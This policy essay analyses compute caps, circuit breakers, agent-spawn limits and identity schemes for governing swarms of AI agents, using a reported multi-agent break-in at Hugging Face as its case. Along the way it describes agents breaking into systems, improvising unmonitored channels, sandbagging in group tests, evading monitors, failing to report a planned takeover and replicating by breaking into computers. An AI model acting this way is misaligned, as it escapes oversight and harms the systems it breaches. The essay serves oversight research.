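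The agents that broke into Hugging Face used ambitious methods for the modest goal of passing a test. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that rogue swarms may tend to have ambitious goals. That may be true of future swarms, but the Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of it.

### Capable models and the claim about limited systems

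All three companies used highly capable models. Some of OpenAI's agents could find unknown software flaws on their own, so the danger didn't come from combining harmless agents. The cases are therefore more direct evidence about whether agents coordinate than about whether weak systems can combine into a strong one.

OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation and gave each a finite budget. Once the agents could communicate, an agent near the end of its budget could leave its notes to a successor. Such relays let a group outlast its members' memory and planning horizon. But finding the board, understanding it and inventing rules for it may require a capable model with plenty of time to think. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could reason. In Anthropic's programming experiment, too, the older models were the ones that got in one another's way.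 Limiting each agent's compute might therefore make this kind of organisation less likely, even if it doesn't prevent simpler coordination such as price matching, which much weaker programs have managed.

People can also provide the organisation that weak agents lack. Anderson mentions a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among several AI agents to get around their safeguards. This is closer to the danger described in the argument about limited systems.

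## Caps on the total compute of an AI system

OpenAI's group of agents continued even though each agent had its own computation budget, so a regulator might instead limit the computation of the whole group. An *aggregate cap* limits the combined compute or capability of connected systems.

Rules on compute use two units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a job. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second. Developers need compute for *training*, which builds a model from data, and for *inference*, which runs the finished model. They train a model once, but the total compute used for inference grows with every copy and every hour it runs.

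### Why thresholds for single models miss groups

Most current rules count only the compute used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra obligations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, so a threshold can identify the models that need closer attention.

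Suppose a company trains five specialised models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and connects them. The training takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, four times the EU threshold, but each model is below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold with a British code of practice and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the three covers inference, so a model's status doesn't depend on how many copies are running.

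European technical advice doesn't fill this gap either. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss how to define and update the EU threshold. According to Ansari, they limit their framework to training and call enforcement at the inference stage an open problem. The Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Ansari finds that nobody has worked out what this means for models once they are running.

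A developer can also make up for less training with more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), consider a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose developer raises its inference compute a thousandfold, from the usual 10¹¹ FLOP to 10¹⁴. Running a thousand copies on the same problem would use the same amount. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. The gain is limited because performance tends to level off, and Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

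The obvious repair is to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms,

a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute),

and calls it imperfect. If a and b are equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute gets the same score. For groups, the trouble is that a score like this treats all inference alike. A thousand copies that vote on a question and make the same mistakes would raise it as much as a thousand copies that each search a different company's files. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the effect of inference on performance among the things that remain uncertain. There is also a problem of timing. A training threshold can apply before a model is released, when nobody knows how many copies will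 run or what they will be connected to.

### How Aguirre counts compute

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, starts from the output instead of the model. He defines the *compute causal graph* of an output as the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. Aguirre is deliberately cautious and counts any earlier computation that could have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

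The graph includes the inference that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If any of the input came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's inference and training, and so on backwards. It stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input.

Three quantities follow from this:

- *Training Compute* is the total compute in the causal graph of a model.
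- *Output Compute* is the total compute in the causal graph of an output, including the training of every model involved.
- *Inference Compute Rate* is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

If C(k) is the Output Compute of output k and t(k) is the time at which it appears, the rate is

[C(k+1) − C(k)] / [t(k+1) − t(k)].

For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the computers it runs on.

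Several rules include compute that a count of single training runs would miss. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, adds to the total. If a developer *distils* a large model by training a small one on its answers, the small model's total includes the large one's compute. A small model trained with 10²³ FLOP on the answers of a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ therefore counts as slightly more than 4 × 10²⁶. Discarded models don't count if a person chose to discard them. It seems they would count if software made the choice, because their results would then have influenced which model was kept. A developer who trained ten models with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and let a program keep the best would have a Training Compute of 2 × 10²⁷.

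In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that governments set two hard limits and two lower thresholds for reporting.

| | Total compute | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Nobody may exceed | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, every output would carry a cryptographic certificate of its compute. Aguirre put the total cap above the training compute of any AI system that existed in early 2025, and would let governments adjust it.

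### Which groups the total cap stops

Suppose three developers each train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each model is well below 10²⁷, so each may run alone. Now a company connects them. The first model searches the scientific literature, the second designs an experiment based on what the first found, and the third writes the instructions for a laboratory robot. All three could have changed the instructions, so the Output Compute is

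3 × 4 × 10²⁶ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

plus a negligible amount for inference. The instructions exceed the cap, although no single model does. Any combination of two of the models would pass.

The example depends on what the cap applies to, which Aguirre doesn't define consistently. The chapter limits the total compute "going into any AI model output", which makes it an aggregate cap. But the essay's example of how a government might introduce the cap applies the same number to training runs, and its table of risk tiers applies it to "any model". Under those versions, the cap wouldn't restrict all three models from working together.

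Even under the stricter version, a large group of smaller models can pass.

| Training of each model | Unrelated models that may contribute to one output |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |

A patchwork AGI built from several hundred specialised models could therefore fit under the cap if each model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the models were all fine-tuned from the same base model, far more could fit, because the graph is a set, so their shared training appears in it only once.

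For the same reason, copies of one model add only their own inference to the total. Ten thousand copies of a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP stay under the cap, while three different models trained with that much compute each exceed it together. This partly suits a cap on capability, since copies share their blind spots and a mixed group can do more. But it also discourages developers from having different systems check one another, which was Drexler's main advice for preventing collusion. A reviewer that can block an output is part of that output's causal graph, so every independent reviewer adds its compute to the total, and a developer near the cap would reduce that total by using copies instead.

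Human involvement also changes the total. If a scientist substantially rewrites the second model's design before the third model sees it, the graph stops there and only 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP count towards the robot's instructions, but if the scientist just clicks "approve", all three models count. The rule therefore favours groups in which people do some of the work. This is probably desirable, but somebody would have to decide how much rewriting is significant. Without such breaks, the totals could become absurdly large. An agent that reads a web page written by another company's model would have that model's training compute added to its total, and a few pages from different models might be enough to put it over the cap.

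### What the rate cap permits

Since copies hardly affect the total, the limit on speed has to do most of the work against a large swarm. How many agents it allows depends on some assumptions:

- Each agent runs on a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Many models use only a part of their parameters at a time.
- Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.
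- Each agent produces 50 tokens a second without pause.
- The chips run at full utilisation, meaning that they spend all their capacity on this work.

An agent then needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

| Agents | Compute used | Share of reporting threshold | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10% | 0.1% |
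| 100,000 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100 times | 100% |

The cap allows about ten million agents to work together. A group the size of the one on OpenAI's message board would use about 1% of the compute that would require its operator to report anything.

The assumptions could easily be off by a factor of several. Agents also use compute to read text, and they read a lot of it. If this made each agent use ten times as much compute, 1,200 of them would still use only 12% of the reporting threshold, and the cap would allow a million. Poor utilisation would also reduce the number of agents allowed if a regulator counts what the chips could do at full speed. At 30% utilisation, the cap would allow three million agents.

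OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem offers a rough check. Its 10,000 agents used about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or 410,000 tokens a second. That is 41 tokens a second per agent, close to the 50 assumed here. If the model had 10¹¹ active parameters, which is a guess, the group used about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 8% of the reporting threshold. The total would be 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold for training compute.

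The two caps also interact. A connected group running at the maximum speed would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. Its outputs would then exceed the total cap if its agents had kept building on one another's results without a significant contribution from a person. The 1,200 agents would need more than 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Aguirre's definitions count a million agents as one group only if they influence one another. Agents that never exchange anything have separate causal graphs, so their speeds are not added together. A company could therefore run any number of these agents under the cap, such as one assistant for each customer. But Aguirre's rule of thumb, the speed of the computers doing the inference, would count all agents on the same machines together. The definitions match the danger better, because agents combine their abilities through their connections, but the rule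 of thumb is much easier to measure.

### What the cap is for

A group of ten million connected agents is not a limited system. If Ord's estimate of how a team's speed grows with its size held at that scale, the group would work about 3,000 to 80,000 times as fast as a single agent. The caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer control them, and Aguirre doesn't claim that they would keep such a group limited. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and says that a limit is unlikely to stop general AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low.

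So the break-in at Hugging Face is not a counterexample to the proposal, but it does show that a cap for preventing superintelligence does not address most of the danger from groups of limited systems. To affect 1,200 agents, the rate cap would have to be around 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten thousand times lower than the proposed one. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, so the lower cap would equal about ten H100s. A regulator enforcing it would have to supervise a great many ordinary businesses.

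For dangers from systems below the caps, Aguirre proposes stricter legal liability as a measure governments could introduce quickly. Companies would be liable for any harm from a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system, even if they had not been careless. A company could avoid this strict standard by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, by showing that it is safe and controllable, or by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. Aguirre thinks large-scale risks will ultimately need comprehensive regulation, with licences that depend on a system's capability. The exemptions for weak, narrow or passive systems could then become lighter rules.

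These exemptions bring back the problem of judging systems one at a time. Every member of a patchwork AGI might be exempt for being narrow, even though the network as a whole is general. Aguirre at one point describes an AI system as consisting of connected neural networks and other software, and a court that followed this description could assess the whole network. But the compute exemption would remain, and a tenth of the rate cap is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is enough for a million agents under the assumptions above.

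### How other proposals limit compute

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building it for 20 years. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take more political will than his own. He describes it as more centralised, because all frontier development would go through one international body. He also says it relies on outright prohibitions, whereas he prefers graduated restrictions.

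One of those prohibitions rules out AIs that improve other AIs. It applies only to "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation and not from a human programmer. A reader objected in the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path* that this category includes almost every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. The rule would stop a group of AIs from designing more capable successors, a runaway process that also worries Aguirre, but it wouldn't stop the group from sharing notes or attacking another company. In an emergency, the plan allows a developer or the company that supplies the computers to be called on to shut down a running model. That works on a group if somebody notices in time what the group is doing.

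Earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a Moratorium Threshold, above which states would agree not to develop AI systems, and a Danger Threshold, above which they would regulate the development of such systems.

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty with much lower numbers than Aguirre's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

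- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP for finished models, including all models that exist when the treaty takes effect;
- advance approval and monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP;
- declaration and monitoring of every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The treaty limits each training run separately, so a developer could train many models just below the limit and connect them. Its rule on clusters applies to all the chips in a cluster combined, however many models they run. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to do a job together.

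The cluster rule is meant to catch secret training. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. However, the largest cluster that can go undeclared could also run almost 1,600 agents at 10¹³ FLOP/s each. The number would be lower in practice because chips tend to be less efficient at inference than at training, but a group of several hundred agents might still not need to be declared.

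Connection speed is also a poor sign that agents are working together. At about four bytes per token, sending everything OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents wrote would take about 13 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,000 of the treaty's 25 gigabits a second. Agents in many small clusters could exchange all their messages over ordinary internet connections. A regulator would have to argue that such clusters were "networked to perform workloads together".

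Companies may go on running existing models in declared clusters under monitoring, with no cap on the number of copies. The treaty's technical body may restrict chip speed, but only to make sure nobody is secretly training a model. Scher and colleagues defend the lack of a cap by arguing that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. If a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running already existed, they write, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. Agents that were only running carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in was no catastrophe, but it makes leaving inference uncapped harder to defend than it was in 2025.

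According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the revoked US order also required reports on data centres that could reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same limit that Aguirre's cap would set.

| | Training | Speed or hardware | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | extra obligations above 10²⁵ FLOP | none | not counted |
| US order (revoked) | reports above 10²⁶ FLOP | reports on data centres from 10²⁰ FLOP/s | not counted |
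| Aguirre | cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on everything behind an output | cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | counted and capped |
| Scher and colleagues | ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | declaration above 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | monitored but not capped |

Aguirre's proposal is the only one of these four that limits what a group of finished models may do together, and its limits are far above the size of any group in the incidents of 2026. The MIRI draft treaty would affect such groups mainly by restricting the training of their members. DeepSeek-V3, which predates the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban new models of that size, and almost certainly new models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. But Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone can download. Those models could stay in use, and the treaty doesn't limit how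 many may work together.

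## Limits on how agents in a network interact and grow

Compute caps limit the hardware a group may use. An operator can also limit which agents contact one another and how fast they create new ones, and can tighten these limits if the group suddenly becomes more capable. Such limits could restrain a group of 1,200 agents, which would use far too little compute to reach the caps Aguirre proposes. It is hard to choose the limits before anyone knows what the group can do.

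### Firewalls, quotas and emergency slow-downs

Tomašev and colleagues propose structural controls for a closed market in which AI agents trade services under rules the operator can change. The simplest is to divide the market into sub-markets with firewalls between them. For example, agents that run code might be in one sub-market and agents that can read databases in another. A coding agent that needs data has to send its request to a data agent through a gateway, which the operator monitors and deliberately slows. The gateway checks every request, then forwards or refuses it. In Spera's model, the firewall removes the channel that a dangerous combination needs. The firewall can still fail if the gateway judges each request separately and the harm comes from many requests that each look harmless.

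The cap on a group of agents tightens as the group shows more capability. Monitors measure how much of the market's compute the group has gathered, how fast agents create other agents, and how often agents succeed at benchmark tasks. If any of these figures crosses a threshold, software automatically quarantines the agents involved and imposes strict quotas on their resources.

In an emergency, the operator can disable the riskiest functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves, or slow all exchanges between agents. Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. These would respond to a surge in transactions, a coalition taking an unusual share of resources, or agents inventing tools unusually fast. A breaker might first raise fees or limit the request rate for the fastest agents, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity.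 A halt also alerts the people in charge, and full activity resumes once they have identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A pause has to reach every agent. Shutting down an organiser may leave the agents it created running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass the shutdown signal on to the agents below it. They also suggest giving agents a fixed lifespan in case the signal doesn't arrive.

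Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and they give no numbers for the thresholds.

### Warning signs of a more capable group

The most direct sign of a patchwork AGI is a growing number of tasks that only a coalition can solve. An operator could keep a set of test tasks from many fields and record which ones single agents solve and which ones only groups solve. A group also makes more attempts at each task, which raises its chance of success even if its members don't combine their skills. A fair comparison would therefore give a single agent as many attempts as the group has members.

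The rate at which agents create agents has a natural threshold. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) supposes that each agent makes b attempts to create another and that the operator's software approves each attempt with probability p. The average number of new agents per agent is then

m = bp.

A family of agents eventually dies out if m, the average number of new agents each agent creates, is 1 or less, and may keep growing if m is above 1. Suppose each agent makes five attempts to create another. If 15% of attempts are approved, m is 0.75, and a single founder leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents in total, including itself. If 25% are approved, m is 1.25, and the tenth generation is on average about seven and a half times the size of the first.

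The figure to watch is therefore the number of new agents per existing agent. Ten agents that create 15 others are a growing family, unlike a thousand agents that create only 300. Reviewing requests one by one doesn't reveal this growth, because any single request may look reasonable. *Reachability, Not Observation* concludes that above the threshold, only a limit on the total number of agents contains the growth.

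Developers can build a limit on the number of agents into the software. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire specialists, but the software prevents it from employing more than eight at a time. The chief executive can still fire one specialist and hire another, so more than eight can contribute to a long task.

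The third sign appears in the *interaction graph*, which shows each agent as a point and each exchange between two agents as a line. Tomašev and colleagues would look for stable clusters with heavy traffic, but two of OpenAI's groups show why this could miss a lot. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent few messages for the amount they wrote, so a very capable group may talk relatively little. On the message board used in the Hugging Face break-in, agents came and went, leaving notes for their successors. A graph of individual agents would show many brief contacts even though the group lasted for days, so a monitor would do better to track the board itself.

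Clusters can also be harmless. A company's payroll agents would probably form one, for example, so Tomašev and colleagues treat a cluster as more worrying if it also gathers resources and suddenly gets better at solving problems. Reid and colleagues find that the infrastructure to monitor clusters for these signs on the open internet doesn't exist yet.

### False alarms and late detection

As a hypothetical example of a tiered trigger, suppose the agents in a sub-market usually create an average of 100 new agents an hour, and the hourly number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. An operator might set three thresholds, at two, three and four standard deviations above the average.

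The last two columns cover a case where something goes wrong and the hourly number of new agents rises by 10% every hour. They show when this growth passes each threshold and how many agents beyond the usual 100 an hour exist by then. They leave out random variation and assume that the earlier responses had no effect.

| Threshold (new agents per hour) | Response | False alarms | Passed in hour | Extra agents by then |
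|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | higher fees for creating agents | 16 a month | 4 | 110 |
| 160 | quarantine and a freeze on new agents | 1 a month | 5 | 172 |
| 180 | pause of all non-essential activity | 1 in 3.6 years | 7 | 344 |

If the operator's only response were a full pause, a threshold of 140 would stop the market by mistake about every other day, but raising it to 180 would let three times as many extra agents appear. Tiers reduce this trade-off because a false alarm at the lowest threshold triggers only a temporary fee.

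The three thresholds help less when growth is very fast or very slow. If the number of new agents per hour doubled every hour, it would reach 200 in the first hour and pass all three thresholds at once. If it rose by 1% an hour, the average would take 60 hours to pass the last threshold, and by then there would be over 2,000 extra agents. Random variation would probably set off the alarm sooner. To catch slow growth, the operator would need a second trigger based on the trend over several days.

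Even a well-placed threshold fails if the data arrive late. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested a circuit breaker that halts a fleet of agents once its observed losses reach a set tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were observed instantly, but at 2.2 times when observation was delayed by fifty time steps, because agents had already taken actions that nobody could undo.

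It instead proposes a shared budget from which each agent must reserve the possible loss before it acts. This kept losses at about half the tolerance in fleets of 10 to 1,000 agents. Separate limits for each agent were safe with 10 agents but led to 48 times the tolerated loss with 1,000, even though every agent stayed within its own limit. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments, all of the money got past the separate limits, but only $459,000 got past the shared budget.

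A shared budget is a good example of an aggregate cap that prevents harm, but it requires the operator to quantify the possible loss from each action. This is feasible for payments and much harder for a message that might help other agents design a weapon.

### Testing a group before deployment

Thresholds would be easier to set if developers knew how capability grows with the size of a group. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a large collection of AI systems is safe. The developer first lists harmful strategies that work better for many systems than for one, such as launching cyberattacks simultaneously so that nobody can respond to all of them in time. The developer then estimates whether the systems could carry out these strategies together, and finally asks whether they would.

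For the second step, Clymer and colleagues suggest having 10, then 100, then 1,000 systems do research relevant to biological weapons, and measuring how the quality of the research changes. The systems might deliberately perform worse in larger groups to hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators could detect blatant cases by checking a random sample of the systems' individual outputs.

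A developer can also estimate whether the systems could organise an attack unnoticed. For example, if a plan requires 500 forbidden messages and a monitor has only a 1% chance of catching each one, all 500 get through about 0.7% of the time. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If the agents found a phrasing it always missed, they could send any number of messages undetected.

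Companies run larger groups of agents than those in published tests. According to Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while its group for the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000. They cite one study, by Zhan and colleagues, of up to 1,024 agents, in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. They also mention red-teaming by Microsoft, on a network of over a hundred agents, and by Anthropic. The testers tried to provoke failures such as collusion and sabotage in groups of a fixed size.

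Government bodies have mostly contributed related measurements and advice. Crawley and Tanaka cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that agents complete more steps of a cyberattack when they can use more tokens, but this doesn't measure the effect of adding agents. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, advise companies to start with a few agents in a sandbox and add more agents and permissions gradually. They also recommend deliberately removing an agent or corrupting an intermediate result to see whether the group contains the fault or spreads it.

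Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers estimate a critical group size for each new generation of models and keep deployments below it. They present the idea as new and cite no safety framework or system card (a developer's safety report on a model) that sets a threshold for groups. This is weak evidence that no developer had such a threshold in October 2026, when Crawley and Tanaka wrote.

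### How a small test can miss a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka model a group of rogue agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. In each period, the group loses a fraction μ of its members, and a successful break-in adds κ new agents for every existing one. The group therefore grows if its chance of success is above μ/κ. If a test with N₀ agents found a success rate of p₀, a group of N agents that work together succeeds with probability

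p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)<sup>−β</sup>.

The "collaboration gain", β, measures how much adding agents helps. In one example, β is 0.035, and 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate for the group to grow. The group would therefore shrink in a test with 16 agents, but a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

The same formula shows how much the critical size depends on β:

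| β | Success with 32 agents | Success with 1,000 agents | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.2% | 17.1% | 5,800 |
| 0.035 | 12.2% | 22.1% | 463 |
| 0.05 | 13.1% | 26.8% | 169 |

A thousand test runs with 32 agents would measure the success rate only to within about two percentage points, which isn't enough to tell 169 from 5,800. With 1,000 agents, the differences are large enough to measure, which supports the range of sizes Clymer and colleagues suggest. But each run would need about 31 times as many agents, in an environment secure enough to contain agents that might really break out.

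Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that current groups are near such a threshold. The model assumes that a group loses the same share of its members whatever its size. In practice, defenders may notice a large group sooner, which would raise the critical size or even remove it. More generally, if agents help one another, tests that find a small group safe don't show that a large one is safe.

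A test result for one group of agents may not apply to a different mix of models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests how well agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, reports that these abilities vary with which models are paired. Reid and colleagues say that identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, so evaluators must repeat each test. If a group includes other companies' agents, a developer may have to guess how those agents behave or arrange a joint test.

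### Why tight limits are costly and may fail

An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but any connection that lets it do so can also let it cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the "leakage problem". Limits inside the market also make it less useful. For example, if a gateway adds a minute to each handoff, a five-minute job with twenty handoffs takes 25 minutes, and customers may then prefer agents that skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, which works only if customers will pay more for safety.

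A test result can also become outdated when someone finds a better way to assign tasks. In Zarov and colleagues' company of agents, hiring up to eight specialists raised their trained model's score on a set of hard mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. When the researchers put two other models into the same structure, both did worse than single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks. An evaluator who had tested only those two models might have concluded that groups add little. A cap of eight specialists would not have prevented the improvement, since the number of agents stayed the same.

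However, most of the improvement came from extra computation, which an operator can measure. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole company, it recovered about four fifths of the company's average gain. To measure the rest, the operator would have to repeat the tests for every new model and whenever the method of assigning tasks changes. In an open market, the operator may not learn of such a change until success rates have already jumped.

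Closing approved channels may also push agents to improvise their own, as OpenAI's agents did and as the Google DeepMind researchers warned after their experiment. One advantage of gateways over complete isolation is that they give agents a permitted route that people can watch. But the operator can't count on agents to use that route to report danger. As Zarov and colleagues trained their model to work in a group, its agents still almost always refused harmful actions but became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to people. The researchers suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports.

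## Whether aggregate caps can be enforced

The operator of an agent market can count the agents in it and slow them down. But a government that wants to cap groups across many companies must first determine which agents belong to the same group, and companies near the cap will argue for counting fewer agents.

### Where one system ends

Aguirre's compute causal graph seems to avoid this problem, because an enforcer can add up the compute used to produce an output without deciding where one system ends and another begins. This approach works for three models that a company has chained together, but much less well for agents that read what other agents publish.

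Suppose a shop's pricing agent checks a rival's website, and the rival's agent set its prices after checking a third shop's. The graph for the first shop's next price then includes all three agents, although the shops have no dealings with one another. If the third shop's agent reads nobody else's prices, the total for its price includes only its own compute. The graph therefore gives a total for each output but doesn't sort agents into groups. The first shop can't calculate its total, because it can't tell from a web page which model wrote it or what that model had read. Since doubtful influences count too, on a strict reading nobody could certify a total for an agent that browses the web.

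Reading a single page could break the proposed limit on compute per second. Suppose an agent reads a page written by a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and replies ten seconds later. Adding that training compute to the agent's total makes the total grow at 10²⁴ FLOP/s, ten thousand times the proposed cap, though the agent itself did very little computation. However, *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, also describes the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, which would exclude the other model's training. A workable rule would have to use that definition.

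The rule that the count stops where a person significantly changes the input can also give odd results. During OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a coding agent passed ideas between groups, so the graph of the final proof includes the compute of every group whose ideas the agent passed on. If employees had summarised the ideas instead, the graph would arguably have stopped there, even if their summaries had been identical to the agent's.

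This cut-off is a policy choice and doesn't follow from the causal test, since earlier computations still influence an output after somebody has edited it. It would slow a group down, because a person who needs ten minutes to rewrite each message can rewrite only 48 in an eight-hour day. But an operator near the cap could hire people to make changes that only look significant. An inspector couldn't judge these changes by how much text was altered, because changing one number can reverse a plan and rewording every sentence may leave it the same.

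### Copies, splits and merged groups

Limits on each agent raise a different difficulty, because agents can disappear or go unclaimed. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a fictional example in *How to Count AIs*. Someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, investigators find that the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

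If a rule gave each agent a fixed compute budget, cases like this would leave a lot open.

| What happens | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|
| An agent starts 17 copies of itself | whether there is one budget or 18 |
| Agents from several companies do one job | whose budget the job uses |
| Someone replaces an agent's model, instructions and notes one at a time | when the old budget ends and a new one begins |
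| An agent splits into two copies with the same notes | which copy inherits what the original has spent |
| An agent runs for a minute and disappears | how anyone can check what it spent |

An OpenAI agent left its notes on the message board for a successor. One could count the pair as two agents that each kept to a budget, or as one agent that received a second budget.

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. One such unit may include many copies or several models. An aggregate cap on each owner would need only thin identity, because an enforcer could add up everything an owner runs without counting agents. Such a cap would have covered the whole group that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI ran all of it. To cap a group whose members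 belong to many owners, an enforcer would need something closer to thick identity, and no reliable method for that exists.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. Each action on its behalf would carry a digital certificate that anyone could check against a public registry. The AI in charge could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. If it copied itself, the copy would have no resources of its own and would have to share the corporation's. A government could attach a compute allowance to the corporation that its copies would also have to share. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect voluntary registration to fall short, because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check the registry.

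### One operator posing as many

In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many. If a rule allows each agent an amount L, an operator with m registered agents gets mL, so the rule limits the operator only if new identities are hard to obtain. Identities for AI agents are very easy to create. Reid and colleagues report that the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, traced back to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

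*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a reputation system that gives new identities little influence. This limits how much influence each false identity can add, but not how many false identities there can be. If a newcomer's vote counted for a hundredth of an established agent's, a thousand false identities would outvote nine established agents. The paper therefore recommends limits on how fast anyone can create identities, registration costs for operators, and checks for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

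Some online services check that each account belongs to a different person, for example with biometric data. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents, which have no bodies, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. *SAGA* (2025), a security design for networks of agents, lets only users register agents, so an agent's copy has to use its parent's identity and stay within its parent's permissions. This solves the problem of agents that copy themselves, but it relies on each user account belonging to a different person, and one person may still pose as several.

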